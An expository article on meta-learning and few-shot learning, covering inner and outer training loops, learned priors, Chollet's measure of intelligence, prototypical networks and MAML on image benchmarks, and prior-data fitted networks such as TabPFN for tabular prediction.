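# Meta-learning and learning from few examples: the results so far and the forecasts that rest on them

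## What it means to learn from few examples

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is a branch of machine learning in which researchers train a system on many tasks so that it can learn a new one from less data. Its best-known use is few-shot learning, which means learning a task from a handful of examples, such as telling two kinds of bird apart after seeing five photographs of each. The system has usually been trained on a great deal of other data first, sometimes billions of images or words. That earlier training helps someone who has only ten bird photographs, but somebody had to collect the data and pay for the training. Whether that was worth it depends on how many new tasks share the expense.

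Prior data is everything a system took in before a new task appeared, and adaptation data is what it receives from the new task. Sample efficiency, meaning how little data or interaction a learner needs to reach a given level of performance, usually refers only to adaptation data. A system can therefore be extremely sample-efficient on a new task even if its total data use is among the highest of any learner built so far.

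### Tasks, and the two loops

In machine learning, a task is a dataset together with a loss function, which measures how wrong the answers are. Telling cats from dogs in photos is one example. In ordinary training, developers feed a neural network thousands of labelled photos of cats and dogs and adjust its weights (the numbers inside the network that store what it has learned) until the loss is small. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) uses this example to point out that testing the network on new photos of cats and dogs gives no information about whether it could tell cats from horses. Learning to recognize a new animal takes new data and another round of training.

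Transfer learning shortens that round. The developers keep the cat-and-dog weights and train them a little further on horses. This often helps, since noses and ears matter in both cases, but nobody selected the original weights for their usefulness with horses. *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes transfer learning from meta-learning on this basis. In transfer learning, the system's starting assumptions are a by-product of learning the first task, and the training doesn't measure how well they serve a second.

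Meta-learning uses a network's scores on many small tasks to improve how it learns new ones. Suppose we have ten photographs each of many animals, far too few to train a network on any one pair. We can make many small tasks from them, such as cats against horses or horses against otters. The task distribution is the range of these tasks and their relative frequencies. In each task, the network learns from a few labelled pictures and is scored on other pictures of the same two animals. The training procedure then uses that score to change what the network starts the next task with. Researchers call a task with N classes and K labelled examples of each "N-way K-shot", so two animals with one photograph apiece make a 2-way 1-shot task.

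There are two nested processes here. The inner loop learns one task, and the outer loop adjusts the learner so that the inner loop works better across tasks. In the notation of Hospedales and colleagues, slightly simplified:

$$\omega^* = \arg\min_{\omega} \sum_{i=1}^{M} L^{\text{meta}}\big(\theta_i^*(\omega),\, D_i^{\text{val}}\big), \qquad \theta_i^*(\omega) = \arg\min_{\theta} L^{\text{task}}\big(\theta,\, \omega,\, D_i^{\text{train}}\big)$$

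The right-hand part is the inner loop, which finds the parameters $\theta$ that best fit the few training examples of task $i$ for a given $\omega$. The left-hand part is the outer loop, which finds the $\omega$ that makes all $M$ learners do well on examples they did not train on. The symbol $\omega$ can stand for the network's starting weights, the size of its learning steps, or an entire learning procedure. To test the result, researchers freeze $\omega$ and run the inner loop on tasks they held back. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of much newer systems, still describes the split this way, with the examples of one task in the inner loop and the set of tasks in the outer loop.

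The inner loop does not have to change the weights. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) describes earlier work by the computer scientist Sepp Hochreiter on a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. After its initial training, the network kept improving at new tasks with its weights fixed, because the learning now took place in the memory. In-context learning, where a language model adapts to a task from material in its input, also leaves the weights unchanged.

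Language models blur the definition. Their first and largest stage of training, pretraining, teaches them to predict text and has no explicit outer loop over tasks. Hoppmann and Scholz observe that large models increasingly show behaviour that researchers once had to engineer with special training schemes, and that it is hard to say how much of it is genuine meta-learning. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) takes a wider view, treating meta-learning, prompting and some much older statistical methods as one family, in which information about the case at hand adjusts the model that makes the prediction. The wider view is more useful for working out what a method saves, because prior data has to be counted in the same way whether or not training had an explicit outer loop.

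The idea goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (1987). He proposed that a learning system should view every problem as at least two problems, solving it and improving the strategies for solving it, and should then treat that improvement as a problem in the same way. He conceded that the computers of the day were clearly too weak for the plan. Thrun and Pratt (1998) gave a less demanding definition in *Learning to Learn*, which opened a collected volume on the subject. As *Learning to reinforcement learn* restates it, the learner must, on average, improve faster on each new task than it did on past ones. Schmidhuber has never liked the looser usage, and in *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)* (2020) he reserves "true metalearning" for systems that can modify their own learning algorithm in arbitrary ways, which would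 exclude much of what is now called metalearning.

### Why a learner needs a prior

A prior is what a learner assumes about a task before it sees any data from it. In *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*, Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) recall the mathematical result that no learning algorithm is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. An algorithm can therefore only be good relative to some assumption about which problems will turn up, so every learner needs a prior. When data is plentiful, the prior hardly affects what the learner concludes, but with three examples the conclusion depends heavily on it.

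In their example, a biologist has found a new insect species and wants to predict the length of the next specimen. Individuals vary around their species' average with a standard deviation of 2 cm, and species averages vary around 10 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm. These assumptions are admittedly unrealistic. The first three specimens measure 16, 12 and 15 cm, which gives a mean of 14.3 cm. Bayes' rule, the standard way to combine a prior with evidence, lowers the estimate of the species average to about 13.8 cm, because very long species are rare.

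If individuals within a species have standard deviation $\sigma$ and species averages have standard deviation $\tau$, the prior carries as much information as $\sigma^2/\tau^2$ specimens. Here that is 4/9 of a specimen. If species differed less, with $\tau$ = 1 cm, the prior would carry as much information as four specimens, and a biologist who held it could guess a new species' average to within about 1 cm before catching anything. This is a simple case of few-shot learning, in which knowledge about other species substitutes for data about the new one.

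If a species instead averages 20 cm, the biologist with the tight prior still estimates 15 cm after four typical specimens, and needs 36 to bring the estimate within 1 cm of the truth. A colleague with no prior, who averages the measurements, gets the typical error down to 1 cm with four. The tight prior therefore saves four specimens on an ordinary species but requires about thirty extra on an unusual one. A looser prior would reduce both the saving and the loss.

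A person can write a prior by hand, as in this example, whereas meta-learning learns one from other tasks. Binz and colleagues trained a recurrent network on sequences of lengths from one simulated species after another. Its predictions came to closely resemble those of exact Bayesian inference, though nobody had programmed Bayes' rule into it. This is the right target because, by a theorem, no method beats the Bayesian prediction on average across the species in the distribution, under a standard measure of predictive accuracy. But the theorem covers only that average. A network trained on species clustered around 10 cm has learned that clustering as part of its prior, so a 20 cm insect will lead it to a wrong prediction for the same reason it misled the biologist.

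The general theory follows the same pattern. Baxter (2011), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, describes the designer's problem as choosing a set of candidate answers large enough to contain a solution and small enough to learn from a reasonable amount of data. Baxter (2020), in *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn*, a chapter that first appeared in Thrun and Pratt's volume, shows that a learner can find such a set itself if it samples enough tasks and enough examples of each. The guarantee then extends to new tasks from the same distribution. A person still has to guess which sets the learner should choose from, and if none of them suits that distribution, more tasks will not help. But the guess can be less specific. It is much easier to assume that some small set of useful visual features exists than to say which features they are.

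When meta-learning fails in practice, the cause is often too few training tasks. The learned prior fits those tasks so tightly that it fails on new ones, a problem Hospedales and colleagues call meta-overfitting. On tasks unlike those in training, called "out of distribution", a fast learner can become slow or confidently wrong.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet built a definition of intelligence out of this kind of accounting. ARC Prize, an organisation that runs reasoning tests based on his ideas, quotes the one-sentence version. Intelligence, on this definition, is how efficiently a system picks up new skills across some range of tasks, given what it knew at the outset, how much experience it received and how far it had to generalise. Leaving out the weights that Chollet attaches to particular tasks and training histories, the formula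 has this form:

$$\text{intelligence} \;\sim\; \underset{\text{tasks in scope}}{\text{average}} \left[ \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}} \right]$$

Chollet measures generalisation difficulty, priors and experience with algorithmic information theory, which defines the information in something as the length of the shortest program that produces it. Generalisation difficulty is the share of a task's solution that the training examples do not contain. Priors are the share that the system had at the start, and experience is the relevant information it received while learning. A chess program with the right moves stored in a table has very large priors, so it scores badly however well it plays.

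Counting pretraining as priors or as experience makes little difference to this fraction, since both are in the denominator. Only information relevant to the task counts, however. A trillion words of irrelevant text would add nothing to the denominator, so a raw word count overstates how much relevant information a model already has. Nobody can calculate the true figure, because there is no general procedure for finding the length of a shortest program. Test designers instead build puzzles that require very little outside knowledge, and count examples or moves.

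According to ARC Prize, this trouble is worth taking because developers with unlimited priors or training data can "buy" skill, which hides how well the system generalises. That seems right as a point about measurement, but whether it captures intelligence is less clear. In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker doubts that such a sprawling notion reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but grants that this efficiency is one manifestation of it. Skill acquired through priors or training data is also still useful to anyone who just wants the work done.

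### Five questions to ask of a result

Few-shot results are easy to oversell. The answers to five questions settle most of what a result is worth.

1. **What did the developers spend beforehand?** This covers data and computing, and also the human effort of designing training tasks, which papers seldom price.
2. **What did the new task take?** Examples, actions and computing all count, and they can move in opposite directions: a system may need fewer examples because it computes for much longer over each.
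3. **What was the comparison?** An untrained network is a weak rival. An ordinary pretrained network that gets the same few examples is a much harder one to beat. People do not start from nothing either. Thrun, in *Is Learning The n-th Thing Any Easier Than Learning The First?*, mentions the learner driver, who arrives with years of motor skills, language and watching traffic.
4. **How far did the new task lie from training?** New photographs, new animals and a new kind of problem are very different distances.
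5. **Does the learning last?** What a model picks up from its input disappears with the input unless something stores it. Continual learning, the ability to keep learning after deployment without losing what came before, is a separate achievement.

In Thrun's own experiment, from the mid-1990s, several programs had to tell a shoe from a pair of sunglasses after seeing one image of each. Those that started from scratch got about 60% right, where guessing gives 50%. Others also received 100 images each of a bottle, a hat, a hammer, a drinks can and a book. All but one of these reached about 75%, a gain of roughly 15 percentage points from 500 pictures of other objects; the exception reached 62%. The comparison was fair because it tested related methods with and without the extra images, but the new task was similar to the earlier ones, adding just one more object from the same collection of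 photographs. With 20 training examples, an ordinary neural network did nearly as well as the best program that had received the extra images, at 88.4% against 90.8%, although a simpler method still trailed its own improved version by 17 points. The experiment ended with the shoe, so it didn't test whether the learning would hold up over many more objects.

If the shoe had been the only object to learn, taking another twenty photographs of it would have been far less work than taking 500 of other objects. Thrun argued that a learner with many tasks ahead of it can use the 500 photographs for all of them, so with a thousand objects to learn, taking them adds little work per object. In some fields, data on the task at hand is also much harder to get than data on related tasks. Hoppmann and Scholz give the example of medicine, where data on a particular patient or disease is often sparse. A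 doctor cannot order more cases of a rare disease, however many medical images exist in total.

Learning from few examples also matters to forecasts of AI progress, because much paid work has no big dataset behind it. A new employee learns such work from a few weeks of watching and asking, and a system that learned as quickly could move from job to job without separate training for each. If a system learns quickly only on tasks close to those it was trained on, developers must first build training that covers the job, and progress depends on how quickly and broadly they can do so. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence as a system that matches the learning efficiency of humans. Not all timeline forecasts require this, and a system could in principle transform the economy using only skills gained through extensive training, if its developers could afford to provide enough of it.

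## Recognising new images from one to five examples

Meta-learning had its first large test between about 2015 and 2020, when researchers used it to recognise new kinds of image from one to five examples each. Thrun had worked with seven objects, but the new datasets had a hundred classes or more, so researchers could draw an almost unlimited number of training tasks from them. Meta-learning did very well at first. Several groups then found that ordinary networks did about as well when trained more carefully on the same images, which changed how researchers interpreted the early results.

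### Omniglot, miniImageNet and how a trial runs

Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019), in *The Omniglot challenge*, look back on the first of these datasets, which they released in 2015. Omniglot contains 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, with each character drawn by 20 people. In the original test, a person or program sees one image of an unfamiliar character and must pick out the same character from 20 drawings, all from one alphabet. People chose wrongly at most 4.5% of the time. They answered quickly and had no reward for accuracy, so they could probably do better.

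*Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) added a set of photographs called miniImageNet. It was drawn from ImageNet, a standard collection with about 1,200 photographs in each of 1,000 classes, which was awkward to run experiments on. miniImageNet has 100 of those classes, with 600 images each, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. Most later work uses a different choice of 100 classes, with 64 for training, 16 for tuning and 20 for the final test.

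In a 5-way 1-shot trial, the experimenter draws five of the 20 test classes at random and gives the learner one labelled image of each. The learner then sorts more images from those five classes, and guessing would get 20% right. The experimenter repeats this several hundred times with fresh draws and averages the scores. Training consists of similar trials on the 64 training classes, because Vinyals and colleagues held that training conditions should match test conditions. The adaptation data is five images, or 25 in the 5-shot version, and the prior data is 38,400 labelled photographs.

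### Prototypical networks

Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, proposed a very simple method. A neural network $f_\phi$ turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The method then averages the embeddings of the labelled examples $S_k$ in each class $k$, and this average is the class's prototype:

$$c_k = \frac{1}{|S_k|} \sum_{x \in S_k} f_\phi(x)$$

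A new image is assigned to the class with the nearest prototype. Suppose each embedding has only two numbers (the real embeddings had 64 for Omniglot and 1,600 for miniImageNet). Two cat photographs map to (1, 3) and (3, 1), so the cat prototype is (2, 2). Two horse photographs map to (6, 5) and (8, 7), so the horse prototype is (7, 6). A new photograph at (4, 3) has a squared distance of 5 from the cat prototype and 18 from the horse prototype, so it is classified as a cat.

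For training, the method turns distances into probabilities:

$$p(y = k \mid x) = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert f_\phi(x) - c_k \rVert^2\right)}{\sum_{j} \exp\left(-\lVert f_\phi(x) - c_j \rVert^2\right)}$$

The outer loop adjusts the weights $\phi$ to make the right class more probable across many trials. The inner loop is just the averaging, which, like in-context learning, does not change the weights. It is deliberately simple, because a more flexible classifier would fit incidental details of the one or five photographs. Snell and colleagues found that making training harder than the test helped. They used 30 classes per training trial for the 1-shot network and 20 for the 5-shot one, although the miniImageNet tests had only five.

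### MAML

MAML, short for model-agnostic meta-learning, does change the weights for each new task. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, set out to find starting weights $\theta$ from which one or a few ordinary training steps would solve any task in the distribution. With one inner step of size $\alpha$, task $i$ gets its own weights:

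$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_i(\theta)$$

The outer loop then measures the loss of these adapted weights on further examples from each task, and moves the shared start to reduce the total:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla_\theta \sum_i L_i(\theta_i')$$

Suppose a model has a single weight $\theta$ and two tasks, with losses $(\theta-2)^2$ and $(\theta-4)^2$, and the inner loop's step size $\alpha$ is 0.25. If the weight starts at 3, the first task's gradient is 2, so one inner step moves the weight to 2.5 and reduces the loss from 1 to 0.25. The second task's gradient is −2, so one step moves the weight from 3 to 3.5 and also reduces that task's loss to 0.25. The total loss after adaptation is 0.5. If the weight starts at 2, the first task's loss is already zero, but one step on the second task moves the weight only to 3 and leaves a loss of 1. The outer gradient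 at a starting weight of 2 is −1, so the outer loop raises the starting weight, which settles at 3 if the outer steps are small enough.

Ordinary training on both tasks at once would also settle at 3, so MAML adds nothing in this case. It helps when one task is quicker to learn than the other. If the loss for the task at 4 is twice as steep, $2(\theta-4)^2$, one inner step solves that task from any start. So MAML puts the start at 2, which already solves the other task, and both losses are zero after one step. Ordinary training minimises the losses before any adaptation, which puts the weight at about 3.33. One step from there leaves a loss of 0.44 on the task at 2.

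MAML takes a lot of computation because differentiating through the inner step requires second derivatives. Finn and colleagues also tried a version that leaves them out, and its accuracy on miniImageNet was less than a percentage point lower, well within the margin of error.

In the original results, both methods looked clearly more accurate than an ordinary classifier, shown in the first row below. That classifier was trained on the same training classes and then fine-tuned (trained a little further) on the few new examples. Vinyals and colleagues ran it on Omniglot, and Finn and colleagues quote an earlier result for miniImageNet.

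| | Omniglot, 20-way 1-shot | Omniglot, 20-way 5-shot | miniImageNet, 5-way 1-shot | miniImageNet, 5-way 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, fine-tuned | 72.9% | 92.3% | 28.9% | 49.8% |
| Prototypical networks | 96.0% | 98.9% | 49.4% | 68.2% |
| MAML | 95.8% | 98.9% | 48.7% | 63.1% |

### Ordinary training catches up

The accuracy in the first row is misleadingly low. In *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) reimplemented the main methods with the same small network and training tricks. Their plain baseline learns to classify all the training classes at once. For a new task, it keeps the network fixed and trains only a new last layer. Earlier versions lacked data augmentation, the routine practice of training on cropped, flipped and recoloured copies of each image. Adding it raised the baseline's 5-shot accuracy on miniImageNet from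 54.5% to 62.5%, against 62.7% for MAML and 64.2% for prototypical networks. (Prototypical networks reached 66.7% with the larger training trials that Snell and colleagues had used.) In 1-shot trials the baseline still trailed MAML, at 42.1% against 46.5%. Changing the last layer to compare only the directions of embeddings, not their lengths, raised the baseline to 48.2%.

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification*, pushed the same idea further. They merged all the miniImageNet training tasks into one 64-way classification problem, trained a 12-layer network on it, froze the network, and fitted a simple linear classifier to its features for each new task. This scored 62.0% in 1-shot trials and 79.6% in 5-shot trials, while the best meta-learning method on a similar network had scored 62.6% and 78.6%. Training a fresh copy of the network to reproduce the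 first one's outputs raised the scores to 64.8% and 82.1%. The prior data was the same 38,400 photographs, so the higher scores didn't come from extra data. In a separate test with a larger network, features learned without any labels did as well in 5-shot trials as features learned with labels, at about 74% each.

Dhillon, Chaudhari and colleagues (2019), in *A Baseline for Few-Shot Image Classification*, had also found that fine-tuning an ordinary network was a strong baseline. They used this result to show how poorly the benchmarks of the time distinguished between methods, and did not present fine-tuning as the solution to few-shot learning.

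An experiment on MAML helps to explain why the methods scored so similarly. Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, trained it as usual and then stopped the inner loop from changing parts of the network during testing. The last layer has to change, because its five outputs stand for different classes in each trial. Freezing every other layer lowered 1-shot accuracy on miniImageNet only from 46.9% to 46.3%, and 5-shot accuracy from 63.1% to 61.0%. They then trained a version whose inner loop changed only the last layer, removed that layer after training, and classified new images by how similar their features were to those of the labelled examples. This version scored 48.0% on 1-shot and 62.2% on 5-shot.

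So MAML's inner loop barely changed the features. The outer loop had already learned features that suited new classes, and the model mostly reused them for each new task. Finn and colleagues had remarked in 2017 that adjusting mainly the top layer might be enough. But if performance depends mostly on good features, any training that produces them should do nearly as well, as the plain baselines showed.

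### Harder and less familiar tests

The near-perfect Omniglot scores came from an easier task than the original. Most groups mixed characters from different alphabets, which are easier to tell apart, and rotated each character by quarter turns to create extra training classes. When Lake and colleagues ran prototypical networks on the original task, the error rate rose from 4.0% to 13.7%. An ordinary network trained to classify the 964 training characters had an error rate of 13.5%, so meta-learning gave no advantage on this task. With five training alphabets instead of 30, the error rates were about 30% for prototypical networks and 23% for the ordinary network.

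The program that Lake and colleagues had published with the dataset did far better, with error rates of 3.3% after training on 30 alphabets and about 4% after five. It represents each character as a small program for drawing it stroke by stroke, and it learned from recordings of people drawing as well as from images. Its designers therefore supplied much of its prior, a drawback that a count of training images doesn't reflect. Neural networks could also beat the human figure if their training was varied enough. One reached an error rate of 1.5% on characters from a single alphabet, using rotated classes and randomly distorted images. Lake and colleagues objected that most people know only one or a few alphabets. They also pointed out that no new system had attempted all five tasks in their challenge, which included drawing new examples of a character and inventing characters in the style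 of an alphabet, as well as recognition.

Omniglot remained popular after it had stopped being a useful test. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) notes that most published work still used the easier version of the task. Sun, Tu and Guyon (2022) built *OmniPrint* as a harder replacement because recent methods had become almost perfect on Omniglot.

A different weakness appears when the new classes are less like the training classes, and there was already a sign of it in 2016. Vinyals and colleagues held out 118 random ImageNet classes, and their meta-learning method got 93.2% of 5-way 1-shot answers right, against 87.6% for features from an ordinary classifier. When they held out all the dogs instead, their method got 58.8% and the classifier features got 59.8%. They thought that training trials with randomly mixed classes had not prepared the network to tell similar breeds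 apart.

Chen and colleagues found a larger reversal when they trained on miniImageNet and tested on bird species. With five examples per species, the plain baseline scored 65.6%, prototypical networks 62.0% and MAML 51.3%. MAML did poorly partly because it took only a few inner steps, while the baseline trained its new last layer for 100. MAML improved a good deal when they allowed it 100 steps as well. It had learned starting weights that suited short adaptation to familiar kinds of task, and adapting to the bird species took more steps.

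*Meta-Dataset* (Triantafillou, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) tested the same problem on ten datasets, including aircraft, fungi, flowers, sketches and Omniglot. The benchmark later grew to 13 datasets, according to *Cross-domain Few-shot Learning with Task-specific Adapters* (2021). Some datasets are harder than others, so it is more informative to compare different training on the same test dataset. Prototypical networks trained only on ImageNet photographs scored 60.0% on Omniglot, and those trained on classes from Omniglot and seven other datasets scored 79.6%. On sketches, the broader training raised the score from 49.0% to 64.9%. It improved scores little or not at all on most of the photographic datasets. On traffic signs, which were absent from all training, an ordinary network with fine-tuning scored 66.8%, compared with 47.1% for prototypical networks trained only on ImageNet.

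Triantafillou and colleagues also tested how much meta-training itself contributed, by applying each method's classification rule, such as choosing the class with the nearest average, to features from ordinary training. Meta-training usually helped a little when all the training data came from ImageNet. When all the datasets contributed, it often didn't help and sometimes made results worse.

### What remains of the case for meta-learning

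Some results in the same papers favour meta-learning. Proto-MAML, a meta-learner that sets up the last layer from the class prototypes and then takes MAML's inner steps, had the best average rank on Meta-Dataset. Tian and colleagues later surpassed it with an ordinary network trained on ImageNet alone, which averaged 68.0% across the ten datasets. The best earlier score on each dataset averaged 60.9%.

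Raghu and colleagues also found that, in a small network, features from MAML training scored 48.4% in 1-shot trials and features from ordinary classification only 39.7%. The lower score is hard to reconcile with the 55.3% that Tian and colleagues got from a small network with ordinary training. The training recipe may explain much of the gap, since Chen and colleagues' baseline lost about six points in 1-shot trials without data augmentation. The two networks also differed in size. Until someone matches the recipes, the 39.7% is weak evidence against ordinary training.

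It is also possible that MAML reuses features because of how people train it, and that more learning in the inner loop would help on distant tasks. *Meta-ticket* (2022) reports that BOIL, a variant whose inner loop changes the earlier layers and leaves the last one fixed, beats MAML when the test images come from a different dataset. This fits the bird results, where more adaptation helped.

The most convincing defence of meta-learning, which Tian and colleagues make themselves, is that their simpler method works because image classes don't conflict. A cat is a cat in every trial, so all the tasks can become one large problem. Other tasks contradict one another, and the plain-baseline results provide little evidence about those. Finn and colleagues trained networks on sine waves of varying height and phase, where the same input has a different correct output in each task. A network trained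 in the ordinary way on all the waves could not adapt properly to a new one from a few points. MAML could adapt from five, and it inferred the shape of the whole wave even when all the points lay in one half of the range. The same goes for agents that must run forwards in one task and backwards in another, and researchers have also applied MAML to robots that imitate a single demonstration.

### When large pretrained models supply the features

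For images, the choice of network and training data came to matter much more than the choice between meta-learning and ordinary training. *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification Again* (2023) tests many combinations of training and adaptation methods. After fine-tuning on the new examples, a four-layer network trained on miniImageNet scored 60.9% with prototypical training, 64.9% with MAML and 65.1% with ordinary training. A far larger network with ordinary training on ImageNet scored 88.2%. Much of that gain came from more extensive training beforehand, since ImageNet has roughly thirty times as many photographs as the miniImageNet training set.

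In the same comparison, fine-tuning beat choosing the nearest average for every network, by about eight points for the largest. Reusing good features provides most of the performance on a new task, but adapting them to the task still helps when there are enough examples to guide the change.

These figures are too old to rank the methods of 2026. Large pretrained vision models now supply the features that researchers once had to learn from 64 classes, and someone with five photographs of each bird can use them without paying for the pretraining. These models also make few-shot tests harder to interpret. The 20 test classes of miniImageNet were new to the networks of 2017 because the experimenters had kept them out of training. If a model was trained on a large share of the photographs on the internet, its training data probably included the same birds many times, so the five labelled examples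 may do little more than indicate which familiar species the user means. Testing whether such a model can learn a new class requires images of something that cannot have been in its training data, such as characters from a newly invented alphabet.

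## Networks trained on invented tasks: tables and artificial languages

Tables of data, unlike classes of images, often contradict one another. A column might hold patients' ages in one table and the melting points of alloys in another, and a high value might predict a good outcome in the first and a bad one in the second. No single stored answer fits both, so the network has to work out what the columns mean from the rows it receives. Meta-learning can train it to do that.

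Researchers have written programs that invent tables or small languages, sometimes by the million, and trained networks to learn each one from examples. The programs can always generate more tasks. The researchers also know exactly what the network trained on, so they can be sure that the training data didn't include the real table they use as a test.

### Prior-data fitted networks

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, introduced the method behind most of the work on tables. They called the result a prior-data fitted network, and trained it as follows:

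1. The designers write a program that generates random datasets. This program is the network's prior, because it determines which patterns turn up and how often.
2. The program generates a dataset and hides some of the labels.
3. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, takes in the labelled rows and the unlabelled ones, and gives a probability for each possible value of a hidden label.
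4. Training adjusts the weights to make the true labels more probable, then moves on to a new dataset.

After enough rounds of training, often millions, the designers freeze the weights. A user can then give the network a real dataset and get predictions in a single pass. The outer loop is the training on invented datasets. The inner loop, like in-context learning, happens inside the network as it processes the rows.

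A simple example shows why this approximates Bayesian prediction. Suppose a program generates coins, half of which land heads 90% of the time and half 10% of the time. The program picks a coin, flips it twice, gives the network the first result and trains it to predict the second. If the first flip is heads, there is a 90% chance that the coin is the 90% kind, so the second flip is heads in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases. The training data doesn't include this figure, but the network's average loss over many coins is lowest when it predicts 82%, which is the answer from Bayes' rule. If every heads rate from 0 to 100% were equally likely instead, the best prediction after one head would be 67%.

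Müller and colleagues proved the general version in a few lines. Let $D$ be the labelled rows, $x$ a new row and $y$ its hidden label. Let $q_\theta$ be the network's prediction and $p$ the exact Bayesian prediction for datasets from the program. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{D,x,y}\big[-\log q_\theta(y \mid x, D)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{D,x}\big[H\big(p(\cdot \mid x, D),\, q_\theta(\cdot \mid x, D)\big)\big]$$

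The left side is the training loss. On the right, $H$ is the cross-entropy, which measures mismatch and is lowest when the two predictions agree. Reducing the loss therefore moves the network towards the Bayesian answer, even when nobody can calculate that answer directly. The designers only need to generate datasets, which is usually much easier.

Müller and colleagues tested the method on Gaussian processes, a standard statistical model of smooth curves for which the exact Bayesian answer is known, and the network's predictions were almost indistinguishable from it. In a harder version with no exact formula, the network came closer to the right answer than two standard approximations and ran at least 200 times faster. *Universal priors* (2026) also found that a transformer came very close to the exact Bayesian answer on a different estimation problem. As *Uncertainty Quantification and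 Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) explains, older methods repeat a long calculation for every new dataset, whereas this one requires one long training run, after which the same network can be reused on new datasets.

The proof only covers datasets like the invented ones. Suppose the real coin is fair. After one head, the sharper prior, with two kinds of coin, gives 82% for another head, further from the truth than the uniform prior's 67%. After six heads and four tails, the sharper prior gives 89% and the uniform prior 58%. The biologist with the tight prior about insects recovered after 36 specimens, but here the program never made a fair coin, so no number of flips will settle the prediction at 50%.

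### TabPFN

For about twenty years, the best predictions on tables usually came from gradient-boosted decision trees, with XGBoost and CatBoost two popular versions. These methods add up the predictions of many small flowcharts, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) presented TabPFN, a prior-data fitted network that beat gradient-boosted trees on small tables.

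Its training tables come from random diagrams of cause and effect. For each table, the program draws a set of points and connects some of them with arrows. It feeds random numbers into the points with no incoming arrows and passes them along the arrows. Each arrow changes the numbers through its own small neural network, decision tree or rule for sorting them into categories, and adds some noise. One pass through the diagram makes one row. The program then picks some points to be the columns and another to be the label, and discards the rest. A column can therefore be a cause of the label, an effect of it, or unrelated to it. Finally, the program distorts some columns and, because real tables have gaps, deletes some values.

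Hollmann and colleagues generated about 100 million such tables for each model and trained on no real tables. Training took two weeks on eight consumer graphics cards, which is little computing power by the standards of modern AI.

The main test of TabPFN used 57 real datasets, each with at most 10,000 rows, 500 columns and 10 classes. The task was to predict a category in 29 of them and a number in the other 28. The methods compared with TabPFN included boosted trees, random forests, linear models and ordinary neural networks, which had up to four hours to search for their best settings. Each method learned from 90% of a dataset's rows and predicted the rest, and this was done ten times with different splits. On each dataset, the best score counted as 1 and the worst as 0.

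| | TabPFN, default settings | CatBoost, default settings | CatBoost, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting categories | 0.939 | 0.752 | 0.822 |
| Predicting numbers | 0.923 | 0.872 | 0.875 |

TabPFN needed an average of 2.8 seconds per dataset to predict categories and 4.8 seconds to predict numbers. The rescaled scores may exaggerate the practical gaps between methods, because the best method on a dataset gets 1 and the worst gets 0 even if all of them are within one percentage point of each other. Another experiment by Hollmann and colleagues is more useful for judging sample efficiency. They took away half of TabPFN's training rows, and it still did about as well as CatBoost with all of them. That twofold reduction in adaptation data is modest compared with what people often mean by few-shot learning.

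Once trained, however, CatBoost predicts faster than TabPFN. On a table of 10,000 rows and 10 columns, it makes a new prediction in 0.0002 seconds, while TabPFN took 0.2. That difference matters to a bank that scores millions of transactions, though not to a hospital that wants predictions for a few hundred patients.

### Bigger tables, and data that has changed

The first, preliminary version of TabPFN was built for up to 1,000 rows and 100 columns, and the one in the table above for up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), Prior Labs' report on its September release, gives the new limits as a million rows and 6,000 columns. According to the University of Freiburg, people have downloaded TabPFN more than three million times, and the software company SAP plans to buy Prior Labs.

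Developers now call such networks tabular foundation models. TabPFN's rivals include TabICLv2, EXAONE-Tabular and Google's TabFM. On TabArena, a public leaderboard with 51 datasets, the strongest version of TabPFN-3.5 ranks first of 89 methods. It won 57% of its comparisons with a version of TabFM, its closest rival among the foundation models, and 96% of those with the best method that is not a foundation model. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), the report on the previous release, foundation models displaced boosted trees on standard small and medium-sized benchmarks in the preceding year. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (November 2026) applied TabPFN-3 and TabPFN-3.5 to explosives and similar substances. The models needed no retraining and gave predictions in a fraction of the time needed to tune and fit XGBoost.

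Most leaderboards test on rows drawn at random from the same table as the training rows, but users often need predictions for next year's customers or for a hospital that wasn't in the data. *Beyond IID* (2026) describes BeyondArena, a benchmark that includes these cases. Its makers, some of whom work at Prior Labs, reviewed 1,128 datasets by hand and kept 142. Three foundation models were compared with eight older methods. At least one foundation model was clearly better than all the older methods on half of the datasets, and matched the best older method on another fifth.

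The foundation models' remaining losses were clearly linked to only two properties of a dataset: having more than 100,000 training rows, and requiring predictions for new groups, such as an unseen hospital. The models had also seemed weak on tables with many columns and on predictions about the future, but many of those datasets were also very large, and neither property clearly mattered once the researchers separated the effects. Losses on large tables are expected from methods that gain their advantage from a prior, because the prior matters less as data accumulates. Tables with more rows also take a transformer more compute to process.

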